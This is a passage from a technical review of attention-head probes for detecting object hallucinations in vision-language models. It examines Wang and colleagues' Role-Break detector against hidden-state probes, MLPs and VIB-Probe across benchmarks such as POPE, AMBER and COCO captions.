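*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) studied object hallucinations in some of the same models and found mistakes in the output of the official CHAIR program. The program counted 440 hallucinated objects in 500 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, but 127 of these were errors. For example, it counted the colour orange as the fruit, "seated" as a seat, and an object that the caption said was absent. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, only 9 of 431 were such errors. If Wang and colleagues' CHAIR-style labels contain the same mistakes, some of their detector's score of 96.97 on Qwen3-VL captions comes from predicting the program's errors.

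The other is a simple baseline. For every object in a caption, Wang and Lai showed the model the image again and asked whether the object was there. The probability of a "yes" separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, without training. The Role-Break detector scores 92.9 and 97.0 for the same models on COCO captions. The images and labels differ, so the comparison is rough, but a trained probe seems to gain only a few points over asking the model. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't need an extra question for each object.

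### A hidden-state baseline with one layer

The Role-Break detector outperforms the hidden-state probe by 4.21 points on average, and by almost 10 on M-HalDetect. The hidden-state probe used only the top layer, while the Role-Break detector used every layer with ordinary attention, so this lead doesn't show that attention heads contain more information about hallucinations than hidden states do.

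The top layer is often a poor choice. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.918 at the last layer of text-only models and 0.952 at the best layer. Wang and Lai provide closer evidence from four vision-language models, three of which (LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B) are also in Wang and colleagues' study. They trained linear probes on the hidden state at the first token of each object the model mentioned. In all four models, the probes worked best about 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

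However, the middle layers aren't the best ones to probe in every model. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each layer on answers to questions about films, and found the strongest signal near the middle of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B but in the final layers of Qwen2.5-7B. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also reports a late peak for Qwen2.5-7B, at 85% of its depth. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports median best layers at between 68% and 89% of depth for three Qwen3 text models. *HALP* (2026), which predicts hallucinations in vision-language models before they generate text, found that probes on the question tokens mostly improved towards the deeper layers. A fair baseline would therefore choose the layer separately for each model, using data separate from the test set.

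Much of the detector's lead over the hidden-state probe seems to come from the choice of layers. Wang and colleagues also trained their detector on only the deepest quarter of the layers. Averaged over the six models, it scored 95.5 on POPE, 95.7 on AMBER, 80.7 on M-HalDetect and 90.2 on COCO captions. Its mean lead fell from 4.2 points to 1.5, and the hidden-state probe scored slightly higher on AMBER and COCO captions. The comparison is still uneven, because the detector uses a quarter of the layers and the hidden-state probe uses only one. But most of the original lead disappears without the shallow and middle layers, so that part is not evidence that heads are better than hidden states. The remaining lead on M-HalDetect, almost 6 points, is harder to explain by the choice of layers. A hidden-state probe at the best layer might close that gap too, but Wang and colleagues did not test one.

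### How many labels it needs

Labelled tokens are the main cost of training the detector. Wang and colleagues measured how many it needs by training it on smaller and smaller samples, re-estimating the roles each time. They did this only for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE:

| Labelled tokens per class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.936 |
| 100 | 0.943 |
| 200 | 0.944 |
| 500 | 0.956 |
| 1,000 | 0.962 |
| 2,000 | 0.968 |
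| All (about 2,400) | 0.969 |

The L2 penalty makes it possible to train a probe with 3,072 weights on only 100 examples, 50 of each class. Each example can push the weights only along its own deviation vector, in either direction, and the penalty shrinks any other component to zero. The final weights are therefore a combination of the 100 training vectors, so there are at most 100 numbers to fit instead of 3,072. The penalty also discourages large weights, which restricts the choice further.

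POPE is a favourable case because its tokens are all "Yes" or "No" at the same point in the conversation, and half of them are hallucinated. In captions, the objects, positions and sentences all vary, and someone has to find the hallucinations first. Wang and Lai's 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B contained 431 hallucinated objects by the official count, so collecting 50 would take about 60 captions. That is not much work, but nobody has shown that 50 would be enough for captions.

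### What it takes to run

Once trained, the classifier needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, so Wang and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. But the detector also needs the attention weights, which can be harder to get in practice. Much of the software that runs large models uses fused attention kernels. These routines save time and memory by calculating the head output in small blocks and discarding the weights as they go, so the detector has no weights to add up.

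One solution is to switch to a slower routine that keeps all the attention weights. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B produce about a billion of these weights, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. Recalculating the weights for the scored token alone is more efficient. With 1,000 earlier positions, this takes about 130 million multiplications, roughly 2% of the number the model performs to process one token.

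A fused kernel could in principle compute the source allocation without storing the attention weights. If we replace each value vector in the head output Σ aᵢvᵢ with four numbers that mark its position's group, such as (0, 1, 0, 0) for an image token, the weighted average gives the total attention weight in each group, which is the source allocation. The kernel would have to compute this as a second average of much shorter vectors. Whether this can be implemented depends on what the kernel allows.

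Every model also needs its own probe. The number of heads differs between models, and even where it is the same, as in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, heads at matching positions behave in unrelated ways. A change to the prompt could also make a probe less reliable on the same model. For example, a much longer system prompt may take a larger share at many heads, on faithful and hallucinated tokens alike. The old weights would then apply to shifted inputs, so it would be sensible to measure the roles again and retrain.

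Some newer models have few attention weights to measure. Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, has full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. Each of those 8 layers has 16 heads, so the detector uses 128 heads and 384 inputs. It still does well on yes/no questions, with an AUROC of 97.7 on POPE and 98.6 on AMBER. On generated text, however, this is the only model on which it scores below VIB-Probe on both benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that its AUROC is within about 1.5 points of VIB-Probe's. The gap in AUPRC is much larger. On COCO captions, the Role-Break detector reaches 85.4, while VIB-Probe reaches 93.5 and even the top-layer hidden-state probe reaches 92.3. Someone flagging wrong objects in this model's captions would get fewer false alarms from the hidden-state probe, at least on average across thresholds.

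## Why does it matter which head a signal comes from?

A probe preserves head identity if each position in its input always holds a value from the same head. In the Role-Break detector, for example, the first three numbers might be the log-ratios of one head in the first layer, for every token in training and in use. The probe learns one weight per position, so each weight can reflect how its head behaves on hallucinated tokens.

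A head can take any position in the probe's input, as long as that position never changes. Suppose a probe with two inputs has learned the weights 2 and −1. If we swap the inputs for every token and retrain, the probe learns −1 and 2. Its predictions stay the same, and so does the L2 penalty, because the sum of the squared weights doesn't depend on their order.

A fresh shuffle for every token does much more damage, because each weight then multiplies a measurement from a different head each time. Averaged over all possible orders of n heads, the weighted sum is

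(w₁ + … + wₙ) × (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n

If the heads are shuffled at random for each example, the best linear probe, given enough data, uses only the mean of their measurements. All orders are equally likely, so rearranging the probe's weights doesn't change its expected loss. In logistic regression, averaging equally good sets of weights never raises the loss, so the probe can do no better than to give every position the same weight.

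### Head numbers are arbitrary

Researchers refer to heads by layer and number, for example head 7 in layer 12. Layers are numbered in the order they run, each working on the output of the one before, but a head's number only shows where the model's files store its weights.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives a short proof that reordering the heads in an attention layer doesn't change what the model computes, as long as each head keeps its query, key and value matrices and its block of the output matrix. The layer adds up one term per head, and each term depends only on that head's weights, so reordering the heads only changes the order of addition. A layer with 32 heads has 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, equivalent orderings.

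The swap has to move complete heads. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) considers a layer with two heads of four coordinates each. Of the 40,320 ways to reorder the eight coordinates, 39,168 mix coordinates between the heads, which generally changes what the layer computes. Many newer models restrict the swaps further with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. In these models, a head can swap with another in its group, and whole groups can swap, but a head can't move to another group on its own.

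Heads can do different jobs even though their numbering is arbitrary. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that if all the heads in a layer compute their attention scores differently, their contributions can cancel out on every input only if each contribution is zero. The other heads in the layer therefore can't reproduce what one head contributes, however we combine them.

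Nothing in training would give heads with the same function the same number in different models, so comparing heads across models by number is uninformative. Van Dijk trained L1 probes on three text-only models and looked for heads that the probes selected in all three, counting a match only if both the layer and the head number agreed. No head met this test, and few matched in even two models, but we would expect few matches even if the models shared many heads with the same function. A fairer comparison would match heads by what they do. Li and Shen do something similar when they merge two models of the same design. For each pair of heads, they measure how much the combined query-key matrices and the combined value-output matrices differ, and then choose the pairing with the smallest total difference.

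### What averaging costs

Averaging over heads gives them all the same weight. We can work out what this costs under a simple assumption, which is that hallucinated and faithful tokens differ in their average measurements but vary around those averages in the same way. Let D be the list of differences between the two averages, one per head, and let S be the covariance matrix, which records how much each head varies and how strongly the heads vary together. For any weights w, the squared separation of the two classes is

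J(w) = (w′D)² / (w′Sw)

The numerator is the squared difference between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the variance of the scores within a class. The best weights are w = S⁻¹D. With 1 standing for a list of ones, the best weights and the plain mean give

J(best) = D′S⁻¹D

J(mean) = (1′D)² / (1′S1)

If the heads vary independently, J(best) is just the sum of each head's squared difference divided by its variance. To compare the two in general, we can write 1′D as the product of S^(1/2)1 and S^(−1/2)D. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

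(1′D)² ≤ (1′S1) × (D′S⁻¹D)

Dividing both sides by 1′S1 shows that J(mean) is never larger than J(best), and that the two are equal only if D is proportional to S1. For independent heads with the same variance, this condition means that hallucination shifts every head by the same amount in the same direction.

If the measurements also follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(√(J/2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives the AUROC for four invented cases in which every head has variance 1.

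| Shift on hallucinated tokens | Correlation between heads | AUROC, best weights | AUROC, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads, +1 and +1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Two heads, +1 and −0.8 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| One head +1, 31 heads 0 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Two heads, +1 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

When both heads shift by +1, averaging loses nothing. When they shift by +1 and −0.8, averaging reduces J from 1² + 0.8² = 1.64 to 0.2²/2 = 0.02, because the shifts nearly cancel. Most of this loss comes from the opposite signs. Simply subtracting the second head from the first gives a J of 1.8²/2 = 1.62 and an AUROC that still rounds to 0.82. This requires knowing which head to subtract, so it works only if the probe preserves head identity.

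If only one of 32 heads is informative, averaging them doesn't cancel its signal, but the other 31 add noise. Similarly, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that one head's attention to the preceding token separated correct from incorrect answers, while the average across the heads in its layer hardly did.

In the last case, the second head doesn't respond to hallucinations, but its random variation largely matches that of the first. A probe can use the second head to subtract this noise from the first, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 for the first head alone to 0.88. Something similar could happen in captions, where the share of attention on generated text grows at many heads as the caption gets longer. A head that reflects only this growth would help the probe correct for it in the other heads.

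The inequality compares the mean with the best possible weights, but a real probe has to estimate its weights from data, and methods that use no labels can't learn them. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) started from RAUQ, the label-free detector of Vazhentsev and colleagues, and tried replacing its one selected head per layer with the mean over all heads. They argued that a single head may miss useful signals in the others and that averaging might be more stable. This is reasonable if the only options are to use one head or to weight all heads equally, but with labelled data a probe can learn a separate weight for each head.

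### Averaged and separate heads compared

Wang and colleagues measured how much averaging over heads hurts detection on real data by comparing the first two versions of their detector. The first was a probe on the unprocessed attention shares, averaged over the heads of each layer. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gives 128 inputs, four for each of the 32 layers. The second kept all the heads separate, which gives 4,096 inputs. The table shows the AUROC of both versions.

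| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged | LLaVA-1.5-7B, separate | Six models, averaged | Six models, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 95.03 | 97.06 | 90.1 | 96.5 |
| AMBER | 92.77 | 98.07 | 89.5 | 97.4 |
| M-HalDetect | 78.03 | 85.06 | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| COCO captions | 82.65 | 92.62 | 83.9 | 94.2 |

Separate heads did better than the averaged probe in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark. The gain ranged from 2.0 points for Qwen3-VL to 15.3 for InstructBLIP, both on POPE. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 10 points on captions but only 2 on POPE, although the POPE gain looks small partly because the averaged probe already scores high there. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell by about 40% on POPE, from 5.0% to 2.9%, and by nearly 60% on captions, from 17.4% to 7.4%.

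Averaging the heads again at the end of the pipeline undid the gain. With roles and log-ratios in place, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 93.1 to 81.8 on captions and from 97.0 to 94.8 on POPE.

Part of the loss probably occurs because signals from different heads cancel out. Wang and colleagues scored each head separately and found that, within a single model and task, more attention to the image was associated with more hallucination for some heads and less for others. Most of the other measurements they tried showed the same pattern. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports that switching off some heads lowered the hallucination rate, while switching off others raised it.

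However, separating the heads also gives the probe 32 times as many inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of head identity. More inputs could help for other reasons, or hurt if labels are scarce. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full Role-Break detector needed between 200 and 500 labelled tokens per class to beat the score of 0.950 that the averaged probe reached with about 2,400 per class. Wang and colleagues did not report how the averaged probe performs with small samples, where it might match or beat the detector.

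Evidence from text-only models points the same way but has a similar weakness. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) modified a fused attention kernel so that it also returns summaries such as the total attention on the prompt. The study used Qwen3 models of four sizes to check answers written by other models. One set of inputs consisted of seven attention statistics, averaged over a few selected heads. The other consisted of how much attention the most-attended tokens received at every head, compressed into 64 numbers. Each number is a fixed weighted sum over the heads, so the compression doesn't mix up which head is which.

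The inputs from all heads did better on all three datasets with all four model sizes. The gain in F1, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. But these inputs also measure something different and are nine times as numerous. Volodichev and colleagues point out that the number of inputs and the wider coverage of heads may explain part of the gain.

### Shuffled and summarised heads

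Shuffling is a cleaner test because it changes which head each number comes from without changing how many numbers there are. Wang and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same captions and POPE questions as in their tests of head roles. They took the standardised deviations of all four attention shares at every head, altered them in several ways, and trained a new linear probe on each altered version. The table shows each probe's AUROC.

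| Input to the probe | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, POPE | Qwen3-VL, captions | Qwen3-VL, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deviations | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
| Heads shuffled for each token | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.742 | 0.905 |
| Sources shuffled for each token | 0.808 | 0.904 | 0.710 | 0.922 |
| Deviations sorted by size | 0.672 | 0.915 | 0.724 | 0.934 |
| 32 summary numbers | 0.800 | 0.931 | 0.803 | 0.950 |
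| Deviations without their sign | 0.893 | 0.979 | 0.854 | 0.988 |
| Overall magnitude only | 0.555 | 0.866 | 0.675 | 0.890 |
| Random signs | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.504 | 0.492 |

Shuffling the heads lowered the AUROC by 12 and 16 points on captions and by about 8 on POPE. The number of inputs stayed the same, so the drop shows that it matters which head a deviation comes from. It also matters which source the deviation concerns. Shuffling the sources (system prompt, image, user's text and generated text) lowered the AUROC about as much as shuffling the heads, and slightly more on Qwen3-VL's captions.

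The shuffle test tends to exaggerate the loss from averaging within a layer, for two reasons. First, if it moves heads between layers, the probe also loses information about depth, which the averaged probe in the earlier comparison kept. This may be why scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE fell by 8.5 points with shuffling but only 2.0 with averaging, though the two experiments also handled the data differently. Second, the shuffled probe still has thousands of weights to fit. The best solution is to set them equal within each source, but with limited data the probe will fit some of the noise instead.

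The summary probe avoids the second problem because it replaces all the heads with 32 numbers, eight per source. It scored higher than the shuffled probe in all four cases, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95. Much of the signal is therefore available without knowing which head it comes from, at least when the inputs are attention shares. On POPE, knowing which head each input came from added only 3.6 points over the summary probe for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 3.5 for Qwen3-VL.

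The results differ when the inputs are log-ratios, as in the final detector. Shuffling the heads then lowered the AUROC on captions from 0.921 to 0.567 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.885 to 0.550 for Qwen3-VL, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The summary probe fell to 0.681 and 0.537 on captions but still scored 0.911 and 0.939 on POPE. Wang and colleagues treat these results as confirming the first set, and shuffling does reduce performance in both. But how much signal remains without head identity depends on the task and on how we express the attention shares.

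With random signs, the AUROC has to be 0.5, even if a single head identifies every hallucination perfectly. A token's deviations are as likely to appear unchanged as with every sign reversed, so any weighted sum of them is distributed symmetrically around zero for both hallucinated and faithful tokens. A hallucinated token is therefore as likely to score below a faithful one as above it. The scores between 0.492 and 0.504 confirm that the experiment ran correctly, but they are not evidence about hallucinations.

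Removing the signs of the deviations lowered the AUROC on captions by 2 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5 for Qwen3-VL, so the direction of a deviation carries some information there. On POPE, removing them raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.967 to 0.979 and from 0.985 to 0.988, possibly because a false "Yes" and a false "No" shift some heads in opposite directions. Direction therefore isn't essential on POPE, although the unsigned probe still receives the head and source of each deviation.

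### What the faithful role adds

Subtracting the role and dividing by the spread hardly change the detector's predictions, and the algebra of a linear probe shows why. For a probe on deviations, with u as the original measurement, μ as the role and σ as the spread,

z = Σ wᵢ(uᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ + b = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ)uᵢ + (b − Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original measurements, with weights wᵢ/σᵢ and a different offset. So every probe on deviations has an equivalent probe on the unprocessed shares that gives exactly the same predictions. For example, the image share of the invented head from the previous section has a role of 0.40 and a spread of 0.08. If its deviation gets a weight of −0.02, the equivalent probe gives the share a weight of −0.25 and adds 0.10 to the offset. For the current share of 0.20, both versions contribute 0.05 to z.

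A single offset accounts for all the roles, even in a probe with thousands of inputs. The spreads are slightly harder to account for because the L2 penalty applies to the weights. Dividing a measurement by a small spread makes its numbers larger, so the probe can get the same effect with a smaller weight and a lower penalty. Without further scaling, this could change which heads the probe relies on. Wang and colleagues rescale all the inputs before training anyway, which removes the difference.

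This equivalence holds only if the heads stay separate. Once we average them, a single weight applies to the whole layer and can't correct for differences between its heads. Roles, spreads and log-ratios can then improve or worsen the result. When Wang and colleagues applied these steps before averaging, the averaged probe did slightly worse in 19 of the 24 combinations. But for InstructBLIP, it improved from 80.5 to 89.9 on POPE and from 81.5 to 88.7 on AMBER.

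The roles still make predictions easier to interpret, because deviations put all heads on the same scale. Any score based on the size of a deviation also needs the roles. Suppose faithful tokens have an image share near 0.40 at some head, while hallucinated tokens have either 0.20 or 0.60. A linear probe can't separate the two groups using the share alone, but it can using the distance from 0.40, which isn't a linear function of the share. The small advantage of unsigned deviations on POPE therefore depends on having a baseline for each head.

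The simplest score of this kind is the overall magnitude of the deviation vector. In principle, it needs only faithful tokens, because it measures how unusual a token is, not how closely it resembles known hallucinations. It worked fairly well on POPE, with an AUROC of 0.866 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.890 for Qwen3-VL, but poorly on captions, with 0.555 and 0.675. With log-ratios, the caption AUROCs were 0.460 and 0.310. An AUROC of 0.310 means the score put most pairs in the wrong order, so a large deviation isn't a reliable warning sign in captions.

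Magnitude alone does well on POPE, so the full probe might succeed there largely because hallucinated tokens have larger deviations. To test this, Wang and colleagues matched hallucinated and faithful tokens with deviations of similar overall size, which reduced the difference in average magnitude from as much as 1.75 standard deviations to 0.02 or less. The probe on magnitude alone then scored between 0.499 and 0.502, which mainly confirms that the matching worked. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL respectively, the full probe still scored 0.898 and 0.876 on captions, and 0.916 and 0.942 on POPE. It lost 4 to 5 points on POPE and 1.5 to 3 on captions, which fits the finding that magnitude matters more on POPE.

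The matched test rules out overall magnitude as the main explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the probe depends on which head each signal comes from. Two tokens with equally large deviations can still differ in which sources gain or lose attention across the whole model, and a summary by source could detect that. On the matched tokens, Wang and colleagues compared the full probe only with the magnitude score. Running the 32-number summary on the same tokens would show how much of the remaining signal depends on individual heads.

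## Is a linear classifier enough to read the signal?

Wang and colleagues call the hallucination signal "linearly readable", meaning that a weighted sum of their measurements and a threshold are enough to predict hallucination. Most of the evidence supports this for the amounts of labelled data that researchers have used so far. This doesn't show that hallucination is a simple property inside the model, because the measurements come out of many layers of non-linear computation.

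### Linear in which measurements?

Whether a signal is linearly readable depends on what the probe receives, as POPE illustrates. Teacher forcing pairs every question with both a "Yes" and a "No", one of which is hallucinated. Let x₁ be 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and let x₂ be 1 if the object is present and −1 if it is absent. Faithful tokens have x₁ = x₂ and hallucinated tokens have x₁ = −x₂. A linear probe that receives x₁ and x₂ computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which is ±(w₁ + w₂) on faithful tokens and ±(w₁ − w₂) on hallucinated ones. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common, so both sets of scores are symmetric around zero and the AUROC is 0.5 for any weights. A linear probe that receives the product x₁x₂ can separate the classes perfectly.

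A linear probe on these two numbers fails even though they fully determine the label. When a linear probe on attention shares reaches an AUROC of 0.97 on the same task, the model must already have combined the answer with the evidence in a way that affects its attention.

Attention is well suited to this because it multiplies. In a head's score for position i, q · kᵢ / √d, both q and kᵢ are linear functions of hidden states. For two single positions, taking a log-ratio undoes the softmax:

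log(aᵢ / aⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ = q · (kᵢ − kⱼ) / √d

For two groups of positions, such as the image and the user's text, it doesn't. The log-ratio of their shares is

log Σ exp(sᵢ) − log Σ exp(sⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the image and the second over the text. This isn't a weighted sum of the scores, and the scores are already products of two hidden states. A linear probe on attention shares is therefore a non-linear classifier of hidden states. The shares also depend on the keys of all earlier positions, which a probe on the newest hidden state doesn't receive. If hallucination is linearly readable from the shares, it may or may not be linearly readable from the hidden state, and researchers have to test each claim separately.

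### Control tasks

A probe can score well because the measurements contain the right information or because the probe is flexible enough to memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish these two causes. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

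They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. The table compares a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks. An MLP computes several weighted sums of its inputs, applies a non-linear function to each, and passes the results to a linear classifier.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
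| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task, but it also learned most of the random tags, so its small advantage may come from memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer made the MLP more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably help. The linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linear probes can memorise a good deal too.

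Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe's flexibility, because some representations are easier to memorise from than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods when they read a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are poor stand-ins for real language tasks, because the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, which penalises complicated probes.

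The random labels also have to be tied to something that recurs, such as a word. If every token gets its own independent label, the training data doesn't help predict the labels of new tokens, so even a probe that memorises its training set perfectly has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as random labels on the inputs and omits this detail. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.500 with random labels in their study of hidden states. This is a useful check that no test data leaked into training, but independent labels would give the same result with any probe, so it is little evidence about memorising.

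*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states to predict success on a task. A probe could do well merely by identifying a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there, so the study includes two controls. The first gives all states at a position the same random label. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rates but breaks any other link between states and labels. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

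A similar control for captions would shuffle the labels among mentions of the same noun. If a model often hallucinates chairs but rarely giraffes, a probe could score above chance by recognising the word, without detecting anything about the image. Wang and colleagues report no such control for captions.

### Linear probes and MLPs on attention shares

Wang and colleagues replaced their linear probe with MLPs and kept the inputs the same. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

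| Probe | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96.5 | 97.4 | 84.4 | 94.6 |
| MLP, one layer | 96.4 | 98.3 | 81.9 | 93.6 |
| MLP, two layers | 96.4 | 98.3 | 81.7 | 93.7 |

The linear probe did about as well as the MLPs on POPE and better on both kinds of generated text. This is a good reason to use the linear probe when building a detector from a similar amount of data.

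An MLP scores 2.5 points lower than a linear probe on M-HalDetect. This is weak evidence that the signal has no non-linear part, because an MLP can compute anything a linear probe can. For example, if the MLP's non-linear function replaces negative numbers with zero, as is common, two hidden units can reproduce any weighted sum z, since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Both classifiers receive the same measurements, so the MLP scores lower because training found weights that work less well on new images. This is unsurprising with captions of only 786 images.

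The MLPs did better on AMBER, which is the largest of the four benchmarks at about 22,700 training tokens. They ordered 1.7% of pairs wrongly, about a third fewer than the linear probes' 2.6%. Wang and colleagues write that their linear configuration performs best on all four benchmarks, which is wrong for AMBER. More labels might favor the MLPs on the other benchmarks too, but AMBER also includes questions about attributes and relations, so the amount of data may not be the only reason they did better there.

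There is also weak evidence of non-linear structure on POPE. Wang and colleagues trained separate linear probes for "Yes" and "No" tokens. Although each had half the usual training data, AUROC was higher than for the combined probe in all six models. For MiniGPT-4, it was 0.924 for "Yes" and 0.936 for "No", compared with 0.906 for the combined probe. Choosing between two linear probes according to the answer is a non-linear rule, and the gain is consistent with the earlier finding that unsigned deviations work slightly better on POPE. However, the combined score also has to rank "Yes" tokens against "No" tokens, which may be harder.

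Wang and colleagues don't give the width of their MLPs or say how they regularised them. These settings can decide which probe scores higher. Lee and colleagues, for example, compared probes on the best layer of three instruction-tuned text models. Logistic regression scored 0.935 with a weak L2 penalty and 0.957 with a penalty a thousand times as strong, while an MLP scored 0.950. Someone who had tried only the weak penalty would have concluded that the signal needs a non-linear probe.

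### The case for compressing head outputs

Zhang and colleagues argue that head outputs are hard to probe directly because they mix the hallucination signal with syntax and noise. Their detector, VIB-Probe, first compresses the outputs through a variational information bottleneck, which limits how much detail a neural network can pass on.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the input is the 131,000 numbers that all the heads output at one token. An encoder network reduces them to 1,024 numbers, then 512, then 256. It finally produces a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ for each of 256 coordinates. During training, the detector adds random noise to each coordinate:

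zₖ = μₖ + σₖεₖ, where εₖ is drawn from a standard normal distribution

A linear classifier then turns the 256 values of z into a probability. In use, the detector leaves out the noise and classifies the means. Training minimises

loss = prediction loss + β Σₖ ½(μₖ² + σₖ² − log σₖ² − 1)

The prediction loss is the same as in logistic regression. Each term in the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coordinate's distribution and a standard normal. The term is zero when μₖ = 0 and σₖ = 1, but a coordinate that always has these values carries no information about the token. To carry information, its mean has to vary from token to token, which raises the penalty. Reducing σₖ below 1 makes the differences easier to see but also raises the penalty.

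For example, a coordinate with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3. Zhang and colleagues set β to at most 0.0003, so this coordinate adds at most about 0.0007 to the loss. If all 256 coordinates were like it, they would add at most about 0.18, while guessing a probability of 0.5 every time gives a prediction loss of 0.69. Training therefore tends to keep only the details that reduce the prediction loss by more than their divergence adds to the total.

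Zhang and colleagues tested the compression term by training the same network on the prediction loss alone. On M-HalDetect, the AUPRC fell from 82.35 to 71.91 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 80.79 to 67.34 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On POPE, it fell from 96.40 to 92.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on M-HalDetect, this drop removed most of VIB-Probe's advantage over a probe on the last hidden state, which scored 69.80.

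The result shows that this particular network needs to be constrained. Its first layer has about 134 million of the detector's 135.3 million weights, so it can easily overfit. Compression can only help training find a better rule, because it can't add information about hallucinations that the head outputs lack. Using a simpler classifier with an ordinary L2 penalty might help in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not test a linear probe on the head outputs.

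Wang and colleagues did, as one of their six measurements, and they also reran VIB-Probe. They present the results in separate places and don't compare them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the linear probe has the higher AUROC on all four benchmarks:

| Detector on head outputs | POPE | AMBER | M-HalDetect | COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 95.86 | 97.47 | 83.47 | 92.24 |
| VIB-Probe, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 94.93 | 96.44 | 82.57 | 91.01 |
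| VIB-Probe, original paper | 96.52 | 82.95 | 89.98 | 75.24 |

The linear probe beats VIB-Probe on 17 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and leads by about 0.5 points on average across all 24. VIB-Probe does better on POPE with MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen3.5. The two detectors perform similarly, which is evidence against the claim that head outputs need non-linear compression before a classifier can use them.

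This conclusion depends on how well the rerun represents VIB-Probe. Wang and colleagues say they followed the competing methods' original papers and released code, and both detectors used the same image splits. But the two sets of VIB-Probe scores differ widely on every benchmark except POPE, partly because the tasks differed. On COCO captions, Zhang and colleagues labelled whole sentences, while Wang and colleagues labelled single nouns. On AMBER, Zhang and colleagues used a sample of 5,000 questions instead of the full set.

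The gap on M-HalDetect is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues' main text suggests that they had much more training data than Wang and colleagues, but their appendix describes splitting the official validation set of 3,200 descriptions into training and test parts. If they used only that set, they had about 800 photographs, almost the same number as Wang and colleagues. A shortage of data would then not explain why VIB-Probe did worse in the rerun.

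The original and rerun versions of VIB-Probe also differ in how their AUPRC compares with their AUROC. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, AUPRC was slightly above AUROC in the original paper (96.96 against 96.52) but about two points below it in the rerun (92.84 against 94.93). The rerun may therefore understate what a well-tuned VIB-Probe can do, and on POPE the original score is higher than the linear probe's. The linear probe's scores still show that direct probing of head outputs works well, whether or not the best possible VIB-Probe would work slightly better.

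### A mean shift in hidden states

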